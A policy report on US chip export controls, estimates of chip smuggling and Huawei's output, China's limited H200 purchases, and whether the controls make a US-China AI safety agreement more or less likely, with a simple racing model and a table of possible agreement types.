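CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024, though the true number could have been from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimated the total for 2024 and 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That central estimate would be about a third of China's total AI compute.

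Epoch AI estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways. It arrived at 530,000 using indictments and press investigations of companies suspected of diverting chips, and at 700,000 using reports on the number of dealers in China and how much they sell. The first estimate depends heavily on the share of smuggling that is detected. Epoch AI's best guess is a quarter, but it allows for anything from 10 to 80 per cent.

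Two cases account for almost nine tenths of the compute in the public allegations. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia servers to a front company. The prosecutors state explicitly in the indictment that $510 million worth reached China, but not that the rest did. In the other, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Nobody has shown publicly that the other 50,000 or so are in China. A plea deal in a smaller case covers chips equivalent to fewer than 1,800 H100s.

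Trade statistics provide a separate check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling would explain the gap, because a smuggler has to deceive Malaysian customs but has less to fear in China, where selling these chips is legal. Two countries' trade records often disagree for innocent reasons, but a sixfold difference is hard to explain that way.

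C4ADS (2026), an American research group, used government records to identify at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips bought by Chinese universities and research institutions between July 2025 and January 2026. This number is tiny, but it doesn't depend on guesses about undetected purchases.

### What limits Huawei?

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made about 800,000 AI chips in 2025 and will make about 1.5 million in 2026. The 2026 chips will provide as much compute as 880,000 Nvidia H100s, less than 4 per cent of the 23 million H100s' worth that Nvidia will produce that year. Huawei's best chip calculates about half as fast as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

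One reason is manufacturing. SMIC, China's leading foundry, cannot buy the best machines for printing circuits, so it fits about half as many transistors into the same area as TSMC does. It also loses more chips to defects. If defects are scattered evenly, the share of chips that work is e^(−*DA*), where *D* is the number of defects per square centimetre and *A* is the chip's area. If *D* were 0.2, about 26 per cent of 6.65 cm² chips would work, compared with 45 per cent of 4 cm² chips. This is probably why Huawei shrank the main pieces of silicon in its latest chip from roughly 6.65 cm² to 4 cm².

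Memory is an even tighter limit for now. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* calculates that SMIC could make tens of millions of pieces of silicon for Huawei's Ascend chips each year if it made nothing else on its advanced lines. But Huawei lacks the high-bandwidth memory to go with them. Epoch AI expects only 240,000 of Huawei's 2026 chips to use Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, and half to use a slower type. The rest need smuggled memory or foreign memory that Chinese companies stockpiled before the December 2024 restrictions.

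That stockpile should run out in 2026. If Huawei then had to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, its output could remain around 1 per cent of Nvidia's until 2028. Huawei can produce more by smuggling memory or using slower memory, but Epoch AI finds that its output would reach only 11 per cent of Nvidia's even if it smuggled in ten times as much memory as China could make in 2028.

Satellite images also show the gap. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses them to estimate that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has the computing capacity of 81,000 H100s. This is 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre.

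### What do Chinese developers say?

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in 2026 that compute was the company's biggest constraint and that the main gap with the US was in resources, not technical know-how. These remarks come from a transcript that leaked in July and that DeepSeek has not confirmed. According to Tom's Hardware's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, Liang wanted 200,000 Huawei chips to train a frontier model and got 16,000. He expected the shortage to last about three years.

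Money does not seem to have been the main obstacle. DeepSeek raised more than 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion) in June, according to 界面新闻's *DeepSeek融资会议实录* (2026). Liang estimated that about 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips could do the work of those 200,000 Huawei chips. At roughly $40,000 each, they would cost $2 billion, which DeepSeek could afford, but it could not legally import them. However, Liang was talking to investors, which gave him a reason to blame a shortage of chips rather than a shortage of talent.

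Other statements fit this account. DeepSeek said in its V3.2 technical report that the model had less world knowledge than the leading closed models because it was trained with less compute. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers used most of his team's compute, while OpenAI could devote far more to research. Moonshot's developers said in late 2025 that they trained on H800s and had fewer chips than their American rivals.

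### How can developers with few chips build strong models?

Training one strong model may take only a small part of a developer's compute. OKDIARIO's *DeepSeek pone cifras a la brecha tecnológica con EEUU* reports that, according to the leaked transcript, DeepSeek has the equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips. If these match the H100 and run at 40 per cent of their top speed, they can do about 8 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, enough to repeat V3.2's training run of 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP in about six days.

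But developers also need compute to test ideas, many of which fail, and to answer customers' questions. A developer short of chips can protect its most important training run by running fewer experiments or serving fewer customers. It may then release an impressive model but be less likely to find the next big improvement and have less revenue to fund it. A shortage can therefore do harm before it affects benchmark scores. DeepSeek was preparing to charge more at peak hours, which suggests that it struggled to meet demand.

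Chinese developers also learned to use the chips they had more efficiently. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800 chips for about 57 days, or almost 2.8 million chip-hours. The often-quoted cost of $5.6 million covered only this final run, not the research that led to it.

DeepSeek trained V3 efficiently, but it also relied on H800 chips, which Chinese companies could buy legally because of an earlier gap in the rules. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies bought about 116,000 H800s while they were legal, and DeepSeek used fewer than 2 per cent of that number for V3. Old chips keep working for years after a control takes effect, so V3's success in December 2024 was weak evidence of how the controls would work later. The old chips will matter less as training runs grow.

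### Do the controls hold China back or help its chip industry?

*China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the American think tank CFR, argues that the controls work and that China's shortage will get worse as its need for compute grows. It says that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would leave it below half of Nvidia's output. This looks exaggerated, because on Epoch AI's figures a hundred times Huawei's 2026 production would be 88 million H100-equivalents, while Nvidia will make slightly under 100 million even in 2028.

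A rough calculation still suggests that the controls greatly reduce China's compute. China once provided 13 per cent of Nvidia's revenue, according to Khaleej Times' *US clears Nvidia's H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026). If it bought the same share of Nvidia's 2026 output, it would get about 3 million H100-equivalents in one year. That is more than ChinaTalk's estimate of all the compute China owned or rented, and over three times Huawei's 2026 output. Nobody knows whether China's share would have stayed at 13 per cent without the controls, but it would have to be very small for the controls not to matter.

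The effect on capability has been much smaller so far. The US has received about seven times as much AI compute as China since 2022. Epoch AI estimates that the amount chip companies sell worldwide doubles every nine months, so a sevenfold increase takes just over two years. Chinese models are four to eight months behind, but they might be about two years behind if capability depended on compute alone. The comparison is crude, because American chips are spread across many companies and uses, but published research, better algorithms and distillation must make up for much of the shortage.

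Unless China would otherwise have taken the lead, the controls cannot have set it back by more than its lag of four to eight months. Some of that lag would probably exist without them, because American companies started earlier and had more money. The controls' effect could grow once the old stocks of chips and memory run out and if the US enforces the new limit on renting.

Critics expect the controls to help Chinese AI rather than slow it, because the restrictions give Chinese chipmakers customers who would otherwise buy from Nvidia. Huawei's revenue from AI chips could reach $12 billion in 2026, up by at least 60 per cent, according to Wccftech's *Huawei Is The Biggest Winner In China’s AI Market After NVIDIA Pullout*. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* says chip scarcity encourages developers to build efficient models and design them for Chinese chips. DeepSeek's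 founder, Liang Wenfeng, calls this a historic opening to replace foreign chips, according to TechNews' *DeepSeek 創辦人梁文鋒放話華為一年就可擺脫輝達，美中差距只在算力* (2026).

Huawei needs these customers partly to improve its software, because it learns what to fix when their training runs fail. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei chips, but could not complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. By April 2026, DeepSeek had adapted its V4 model to Huawei's chips and had reportedly used them for part of the model's training. Cunningham points out in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* that "part" could mean the less compute-intensive stages after pretraining. DeepSeek now plans to train more on Chinese chips and expects Huawei to start delivering some for training in late 2026 or early 2027, according to The Standard's *DeepSeek to use more domestic chips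 like Huawei for AI training*.

This argument is stronger against some controls than others. A ban on selling finished chips gives Huawei more customers, but restrictions on memory and chipmaking machines stop it from making enough chips for them, so the extra orders won't help it much until it can produce more. China was building its own chip industry long before 2022, so lifting the ban on finished chips would not end that effort, though it might take away some of Huawei's customers.

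### Why did China buy so few H200s?

In 2026 the US offered to sell China a much better chip than before, and China bought very few. This could be because Chinese companies no longer need Nvidia, but there are several other possible explanations.

ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had approval in January to buy more than 400,000 H200s. By May, the US had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 each, but Nvidia had delivered none. On 14 July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress there had been only "minimal exports" of the chip to China, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). ByteDance and Tencent then received about 10,000 each. In November, Bessent still described a "paucity of orders", which he attributed to China's efforts to build its own chips, Reuters reported. He said those chips were "probably many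 years behind".

Beijing held back sales. China's state economic planner has to approve every purchase, and regulators want companies to keep most of their H200s in Hong Kong. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* explains why the Hong Kong request is almost a refusal. One company's full allowance, which it puts at 100,000 chips, would need about 125 megawatts of power, and all of Hong Kong's existing data centres together have about 581 megawatts.

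The US government also caused some of the delay. In late February, a Commerce Department official testified that, as far as he knew, the department had not approved any sales (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia still hasn’t sold a single H200 to China*). The chips must also pass through American territory, and Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* reports that this made Chinese officials worry about hidden vulnerabilities. Until November, Chinese companies could also rent newer Nvidia chips abroad, which made the H200 less attractive.

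The least convincing explanation is that Chinese chips are already good enough. They increasingly run finished models, but developers still prefer Nvidia's for training. Smuggled servers can sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, which few people would pay if Huawei could supply an equal chip.

If the ten companies had each bought their full 75,000 chips, they would have gained 750,000 H100-equivalents, almost as much as Huawei's entire 2026 output. Part of China's shortage was therefore Beijing's own choice. Beijing would probably have taken the chips if it had been determined to reach the frontier first. It seems to have cared more about building a chip industry that Washington could not cut off, even if this slowed its AI developers for a few years.

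The new limit on renting may help to show which of these explanations matters more. If many data centres stop renting chips to Chinese customers in 2027 and those customers then order H200s, rented chips were probably one reason for the weak demand. If orders stay low because Beijing refuses to approve them, Beijing's policy was the more important reason.

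## Do the controls make a safety agreement more or less likely?

American export controls have left Chinese developers short of compute, though their models are only four to eight months behind. People who have thought about the question disagree on whether the controls make a safety agreement between the two governments more or less likely.

### Five positions

Amodei thinks the controls make it easier to be cautious. In his September essay, quoted by Qian, he wants democracies to keep their lead "as large as possible, to give us the breathing room we need". He had told ChinaTalk in February 2025 that supporting export controls and worrying about a race "aren't really opposed", because he worried about two equally matched countries. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* adds that a lead of 12 to 24 months would help Americans engage with Chinese experts on AI safety. VOA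 reported that Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, thinks talks are difficult partly because China is close enough to believe it can catch up. If he is right, Beijing might negotiate more seriously once it no longer believed that.

Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang has long argued that the US gains when Chinese developers build on American chips and software, and that banning sales to them gives Huawei the customers it needs. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, said in July 2025 that the US should sell China enough for its developers to get "addicted to the American technology stack". Both men were talking mainly about commerce and technological leadership, but depending on American chips would also give China something to lose if it broke a safety agreement.

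Anthropic rejects this view. Tarun Chhabra, who led the American delegation to the Geneva talks before joining the company, told a Senate committee that advanced chips and chipmaking tools are the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap (Chhabra (2025)).

Many Chinese officials and scholars see the controls as proof that American talk of safety is really about containment. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society describes Beijing's view in KNBA's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). If the US wants help with frontier safety while restricting China's access to frontier compute, she asks, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?" In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) of Tsinghua University asks Washington only to avoid new restrictions immediately before a dialogue, not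 to lift the existing controls first. Xiao also criticises Beijing for not saying publicly what it wants from the talks.

Others would trade access to chips for safety commitments. Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024) proposes that countries which regulate frontier AI should share its benefits and use export controls to stop other countries from undercutting them. Some Chinese commentators also expect safety talks to cover access to technology. According to Asia Times, the columnist Chen Xia says that China truly cares about access to technology and looser export controls, but that the US will not compromise on either.

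MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, want to keep safety talks separate from export controls. They propose that technical experts meet regularly without trading concessions, which Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls "parallel" action. McGuire also wants export controls off the agenda, and says that tightening them would not "preclude co-operation with China on AI safety". But he hopes for more from the talks than MacCarthy and Schonander do, including some constraints on China's AI development and modest ones on America's.

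### What the racing formula suggests

Both Amodei and his Chinese critics could be right about the effects they describe. In the racing model, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the follower's enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If export controls raise the American lead from 0.2 to 0.3 and Beijing's enmity from 0.5 to 0.9, safety falls from 0.40 to 0.33. If enmity rises only to 0.6, safety rises to 0.50. Because the lead grows by half, safety improves only if enmity grows by less than half, which here means staying below 0.75.

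These numbers are only an illustration, but the model can also illustrate what an agreement would be worth. Suppose both sides could bind themselves to complete safety. The leader would still win, because it is more capable, but there would be no disaster. The follower would get 1 − *e* instead of *s*(1 − *e*), so it would gain (1 − *s*)(1 − *e*):

| Situation | Lead | Enmity | Leader's safety | Follower's gain from an agreement |
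|---|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Controls, much more enmity | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.07 |
| Controls, slightly more enmity | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| No controls, hostile follower | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| Controls, hostile follower | 0.3 | 1 | 0.30 | 0 |

In the third row, the controls make the race safer but an agreement less attractive to Beijing. The last two rows show that controls do less damage if Beijing is already hostile, because they can't increase its enmity much. But a follower with full enmity gains nothing from safety alone, so the leader would have to offer it something else.

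The lead is easier to estimate from evidence than enmity is. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American developers closely. If complete safety took 30 months, raising the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 would mean extending it from six months to nine. Nobody knows how long complete safety would take or exactly how much of the present lead comes from the controls, but researchers can at least narrow down the controls' share.

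There is no direct measure of how much hostility the controls have caused, and official complaints are poor evidence because Beijing benefits from sounding offended whether or not it is. China's domestic policy is more informative. If the controls had convinced Chinese officials that AI safety was just a pretext, those officials should have lost interest in it as the controls tightened. Instead, each new edition of China's safety framework has treated the risk of losing control of AI more seriously. The controls have therefore not turned Beijing against AI safety, though they may have discredited American proposals there.

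The way Americans justify the controls may also increase hostility. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Second World War Marines. A Chinese official who believed this would have good reason to fear the American lead, which Amodei wants to extend.

### Safety partners on the Entity List

Zhipu, now Z.ai, was the first Chinese company to sign the Seoul commitments. BIS put it on the Entity List in January 2025, saying its AI research helped modernise China's military. Zhipu said the decision had no factual basis. Two months later BIS added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit research institute, also on military grounds. A year earlier the academy had helped host the meeting at which Chinese and Western scientists called for red lines on AI.

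If the US government was right about the two organisations' military links, it had reason to restrict them regardless of the safety commitments they had signed or the safety meetings they had hosted. It was not punishing them for that work. But other Chinese developers could conclude that working with foreigners on safety won't protect them from US restrictions.

The evidence that export controls discouraged Chinese developers from making or keeping safety commitments is weak. MiniMax and 01.AI signed the Seoul commitments about three weeks after BIS listed Zhipu, so the listing did not deter them. Zhipu missed its deadline for a safety framework, but it had already had about eight months to write one when BIS listed it. No other Chinese developer appears to have signed since. The listing may have put some off, but Chinese developers also had an easier domestic version to sign.

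Because the Beijing academy is on the Entity List, an American laboratory would need a licence to send it unpublished test software, and many of the best safety tests are unpublished. The listing does not forbid conversation, and published research generally falls outside the export rules.

Washington has recently been more reluctant to list companies. By September, the administration had held back from listing Chinese companies it accused of systematic distillation, according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. Kyle Chan of Brookings told NDTV that Washington had to "tread carefully" because Beijing could restrict rare earths, and that American data centres rely on many Chinese components. This restraint could help safety talks, but China seems to have obtained it through its control over minerals rather than by making safety commitments.

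### Does Beijing suspend talks in protest?

China has repeatedly suspended talks with the US about shared dangers over other disputes. In August 2022, it suspended climate talks after Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. In July 2024, it suspended talks on nuclear arms control over American arms sales to the island. Its foreign minister, Wang Yi, had warned in 2021 that climate cooperation could not be separated from the wider relationship.

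China suspended both the climate talks and the arms control talks over Taiwan. It has responded differently to chip controls. The US introduced its first broad chip rule in October 2022, and Xi agreed to resume the climate talks the following month. When the US restricted high-bandwidth memory in December 2024, China retaliated by banning mineral exports. Four months after China suspended the arms control talks, Xi still joined Biden in affirming human control over the use of nuclear weapons.

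The summits of 2026 also suggest that Beijing can treat chips and AI safety as separate issues. In September, the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, said the US had taken all national security export controls "off the table". *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that China's Foreign Ministry did not mention the controls in its list of eight results from the summit. Chan found the omission strange because Xi had regularly raised the controls with Biden. He thinks Beijing has become more confident that it can make its own chips.

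The November rule was a harder test because BIS announced it three days before the Shenzhen meeting, which Xiao had asked Washington not to do. Trump seemed to understand the problem. When reporters asked him that day about divisions in his administration over how hard to press Beijing, he replied, "I do not think you want to insult China just before you get there", according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. The two leaders still reached their understanding on military AI, and the Chinese account included a promise of more cooperation on AI, The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports.

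So a new control doesn't have to wreck the talks. But the understanding committed both sides to very little, and the exchange of testing methods that Bessent had predicted was not among the announced results. Outsiders cannot tell whether the chip rule had anything to do with that. Xi also had particular reasons to stay on good terms with Trump. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist, told The Straits Times that "Trump is Xi's best option" because Beijing needs friendly officials around Trump to stop further controls. A Chinese leader facing a more hostile US president would have less to lose by walking out.

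Disputes over Taiwan may threaten the AI dialogue more than disputes over chips do. Harding (2026) reports in *Xi Comes to Washington* that a White House review was holding up a Taiwan arms package worth more than $14 billion. Trump had called such sales "a very good negotiating chip". If he approves the package, Beijing may respond by suspending a dialogue, and the new AI channel would be an obvious candidate.

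### How far can separate tracks go?

The Cold War is an encouraging precedent for keeping export controls separate from safety talks. From about 1950 to 1994, the US and its allies restricted technology sales to the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom. In those years Washington and Moscow also set up a hotline and signed several treaties on nuclear weapons. But the Soviet Union could build those weapons without American parts. A limit on frontier AI would be harder to separate from chip controls, because both would restrict how much compute China can use.

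MacCarthy and Schonander note that in the Lima statement, their own example, the two governments negotiated when and how to announce a policy that each already favoured. Neither side's restraint depended on the other's promise, so neither had much reason to abandon it after a quarrel. The same approach could work for incident reporting or for better ways to test agents, but not for a slowdown that each country would accept only if the other did too.

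### Would Beijing pay for chips?

If China expects to lose more from a slowdown than it thinks the added safety is worth, Washington could offer chips to make up the difference. But Beijing seems unlikely to accept limits on its developers in exchange for the chips now on offer. It discouraged its companies from buying the H200 even though the US attached no conditions about AI safety. Chinese companies did want to rent newer chips abroad. Beijing would value access to those more, but they are also the chips Washington is least willing to provide.

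Chinese dependence on Nvidia is shrinking too. The Korea Times cites a forecast by TrendForce, a market research firm, that foreign suppliers' share of China's AI server market will fall from 34 per cent in 2025 to 21 per cent in 2026. The forecast leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, so they depend on American technology more than the figure suggests. But this dependence gives Washington leverage only while Beijing is willing to accept it. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that Chinese leaders had found Lutnick's remark about addiction insulting, and that regulators then discouraged purchases of the H20.

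Harding, of the conservative Heritage Foundation, opposes any deal that weakens the chip controls. He thinks the US would give up a lasting advantage for a temporary diplomatic gain, and doubts that guardrails nobody can enforce or verify would constrain China. This is a strong objection to selling chips, because the US could not take them back if Beijing broke its promise. Renting them out would be safer because the owner could end a customer's access within days, although the customer would keep any model it had already trained.

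Harding also quotes an estimate that the US has 24 to 36 months to prepare for a Chinese AI industry that is no longer short of compute. If that is right, an offer of chips will lose most of its value within three years, which would be a reason for Washington to trade soon if it wanted to trade at all.

Amodei's version of the idea would apply to whole countries. He wants democracies to share chips and chipmaking equipment within a coalition, deny them to adversaries, and gradually admit countries that are "less naturally aligned" but willing to meet the coalition's standards. China could in principle join, but members would also have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards for civil liberties. China could accept every demand about testing and frontier safety and still be excluded, so the offer gives it little reason to accept any of them.

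### Access to models

American developers could also offer access to their best models. Anthropic announced Mythos on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public. It gave selected organisations a limited version through Project Glasswing so that they could find and repair flaws in their software before attackers had similar tools. The first partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, according to ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*. MacCarthy and Schonander report that the programme later grew to 150 organisations in 15 countries. None was Chinese, and Amodei refused a Chinese think tank's request for access.

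China still benefits from some of the repairs. Mythos fixed a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a free library for handling video and audio, and Chinese users can install the fix. But Glasswing partners have little reason to check software used mainly in China, such as the systems of its banks and hospitals.

Chinese reactions to Mythos were at first less hostile than the later response to Amodei's essay. ChinaTalk describes the mood in the Chinese tech media as "slightly-grudging esteem", and the technology site GeekPark defended Anthropic's decision not to release Mythos publicly. By August there was more anxiety. Stan (2026), in *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos*, reported that China was promoting open AI to the world while privately fearing this closed model. If so, Beijing might value access to Mythos enough to offer something in return.

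Access to a model has some advantages over chips as an incentive. Anthropic could give a Chinese institution an account without handing over the model's weights or adding to China's compute. It could monitor how the institution used the account, close it at any time, and limit the work to a list of Chinese systems that both sides had agreed to protect.

One risk is that a user could exploit the flaws it finds instead of repairing them. A Chinese institution might also have to share its discoveries with the state, or could try to distil the model. Anthropic could reduce these risks by running the tests itself and sending China only the results, though Chinese banks may not want an American company to examine their software.

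Washington would probably block even a limited offer. In June, the government restricted foreign access to Mythos, and MacCarthy and Schonander agree with the technology policy specialist Paul Triolo that giving it to China is now "politically radioactive". According to The Decoder's *Alleged China ties at SK Telecom alarmed US officials*, even SK Telecom, a Glasswing partner from allied South Korea, lost its access when the White House told Anthropic to cut it off over alleged ties to China, which SK Telecom denies.

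Access also loses value quickly. By October, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was producing working attacks almost as often as Mythos in Anthropic's tests, so Chinese defenders had a domestic model that could do much of the same work. Each new American model would make access valuable again, but perhaps for only a few months. An offer would have to come soon after the model was finished, when Washington would be most nervous about sharing it.

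## What kinds of agreement could include Chinese developers?

Chinese developers could agree to do little more than describe how they test their models, or they could agree to stop building better ones. The more demanding the agreement, the more each side loses if the other cheats. The options below start with those that need the least trust.

| Kind of agreement | A Chinese developer would | An American developer would | Each side must trust the other to |
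|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel action | Follow Chinese rules and explain its safety methods | Follow its own policies and explain its safety methods | Do nothing in particular |
| Common tests and research | Use shared tests and definitions | Do the same | Not misuse what it learns |
| Company pledges | Publish a safety framework with clear thresholds | Drop its exceptions for competition | Keep a public promise |
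| Rules against misuse by non-state actors | Keep dangerous abilities out of open models | Screen customers and guard its weights | Police its own companies |
| Capability threshold | Hold back the weights of a model that passes it | Hold back or restrict such a model | Test honestly and act on the result |
| Compute limit or halt | Stop large training runs and admit inspectors | Do the same | Have no secret project |

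### Acting in parallel

Each country could make its own AI safer for its own reasons, whatever the other does. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, calls this "AI safety in parallel". Experts would exchange warnings about new threats and methods for detecting dangerous abilities, but neither government would have any obligation to the other. MacCarthy and Schonander support the same approach, and would postpone red lines and limits on release until the two sides trust each other more.

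Some techniques that make a model safer also make it more capable. Sheehan would want even an adversary to adopt a technique that made a model 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable. Comparing the gain in safety with the gain in capability is a sensible way to decide what to share, although nobody can measure either that precisely.

Sheehan also expects talks to calm the race a little, because American officials who know nothing about Chinese testing will assume the worst. Chinese officials could lie to them, but he thinks a long technical discussion usually reveals whether the other side has thought seriously about a risk. American officials still couldn't tell from such a discussion whether DeepSeek will delay a model because of that risk.

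Parallel action cannot produce a mutual slowdown. Sheehan concedes that it may not be enough, and treats binding agreements as a bonus. He argues that safety work done as a half-hearted concession would fail anyway. This is true of testing, which a company can easily do without real effort, but less true of a delay, which gives defenders the same extra time whatever the company's reasons.

### Common tests and joint research

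Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, consider four dangers of working with a rival. Joint research might advance dangerous AI in general, help the rival catch up, expose secrets, or give the rival a chance to do harm, for instance by planting a backdoor.

By these standards, shared protocols are among the safest subjects, because they mostly record what both sides already know. For example, a common definition of an AI incident would help the planned incident channel without revealing anything about a model. Research on verification is also fairly safe, because a method for proving how much compute a training run used does not improve the model. One side might hide a flaw in the method that would let it fake compliance, so Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing it openly and paying outsiders to find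 flaws.

Testing for dangerous abilities is harder to share. Testers need ways to draw out a model's best performance, and a rival can use these to improve its own models. For example, telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved results on many tasks. A good hacking test may also reveal what its designers know about hacking. If computing facilities are shared, a partner could use them to build something harmful.

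The US helped a rival with safety during the Cold War. In the early 1960s it gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation. These designs were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. A better sandbox for AI agents might be a modern equivalent, if its designers could explain it without describing the model inside.

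In China, Xiao wants a joint technical working group on evaluation methods and on what testing to expect before a release. Sceptics in Washington could reply that China would learn more than it taught because it is behind. That is a reason to choose subjects carefully rather than avoid all contact. Bucknall and colleagues report that China became the largest foreign partner of American AI safety researchers in 2017 and remained so, though most of the Americans' papers had no foreign co-authors.

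### Company pledges that cross borders

Companies could also make the same promises without waiting for their governments. In January 2025 Singer hoped that the overlap between the Seoul commitments and the Chinese ones would lead to an informal consensus across the industry. But a common standard would require Chinese developers to publish the thresholds at which they would stop, and Anthropic and OpenAI to drop the clauses that let them relax their safeguards when a competitor does.

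Nobody can force a company to keep such a pledge, and the record since Singer wrote is discouraging. He presented pledges as a minimum standard, not as a substitute for regulation. They may still be useful as a draft for later rules, because companies more readily accept a legal duty they have already taken on voluntarily.

### Keeping dangerous models from criminals and terrorists

Xiao thinks misuse by non-state actors is the most promising subject for early cooperation. The two governments could name categories of infrastructure that deserve protection and draw up voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable cyber activities. Bessent shares this aim, so the idea has support on both sides.

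An agreement about terrorists and criminals would leave out the attackers that each government fears most. In November 2025, according to China Books Review's *Before parity*, Anthropic accused a Chinese state-sponsored group of using its models for an espionage campaign. The agreement would not cover that group, but it could still reduce a real danger, because neither government wants a criminal gang to be able to shut down hospitals or make a pathogen.

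Even a modest agreement on misuse has to deal with open-weight models. An American developer could comply by checking its customers and protecting its weights from theft, but a Chinese developer that publishes its weights cannot check who uses them. In October 2026, the security firm CrowdStrike said hackers had used DeepSeek's model to attack organisations in 14 countries, according to Ding and Anderson in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*.

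### Why are open weights the hardest case?

Moonshot released Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, on 16 July 2026. At one byte per parameter, the model would fit on an ordinary hard drive, although running it takes far more expensive equipment. If Moonshot discovered a dangerous ability in the model today, it could delete its own copy and ask Hugging Face to do the same, but it could not delete the copies other people had already downloaded. Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* points out that Moonshot also could not limit how those people use the model on their own servers.

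Chinese companies have good commercial reasons to release their models openly. They gave up some revenue by doing so but gained trust, brand recognition and users around the world, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). A foreign bank that would never send its data to Beijing can run a Chinese model on its own computers. Yoon points out in *Why China is suddenly flooding the market with powerful AI models* that outside developers also improve the models at their own expense. Open release also suits companies that are short of chips, because users who run a model themselves supply the compute.

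The Chinese government benefits too. Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* reports that Rakuten AI 3.0, a model partly funded by the Japanese government, turned out to be built on DeepSeek V3. Singapore's flagship model uses Alibaba's Qwen. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) reports that, the day after Moonshot released Kimi K3, Xi urged his audience at the World AI Conference to "encourage open-source".

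American pressure on China to stop releasing open models would look like an attempt to hold back a competitor, because the leading American companies would gain customers if free Chinese alternatives disappeared. By one count, Chinese open models account for more than a third of business use on OpenRouter, a service that offers access to many models (MacCarthy, 2026, *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*). The pressure would also be harder to justify because the US administration's 2025 AI Action Plan praises open models for their "geostrategic value". MacCarthy and Schonander want the dialogue to help make open models more secure without asking China to abandon them.

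#### Beijing's own limits

The Chinese government has started to consider limits for its own reasons. In the summer of 2026, the Commerce Ministry met with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai over a month to discuss restricting foreign access to their best models. *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models*, in The News International, quotes Scott Singer as saying that China would have to accept that "some models will eventually become dangerous".

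On 16 October the ministry published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, its spokesperson said that AI able to write and modify malicious code by itself could threaten national security and "the shared security of humanity" if non-state actors obtained it. The draft would restrict the weights of models that have at least two trillion parameters or rank in the world's top ten, if their developers trained them on "important data", according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*. "Important data" is a broad category of information that could harm national security or the economy if it leaked. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) also lists a training compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, about 24 times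 what DeepSeek used for V3.2.

The draft may not stop many open releases. It exempts technology that is already public, and the ministry promises automatic licences for open-source projects once they register. A model as large as Kimi K3 could therefore need a licence but receive it immediately. Alex Colville told the South China Morning Post that it was unclear what this process would mean in practice.

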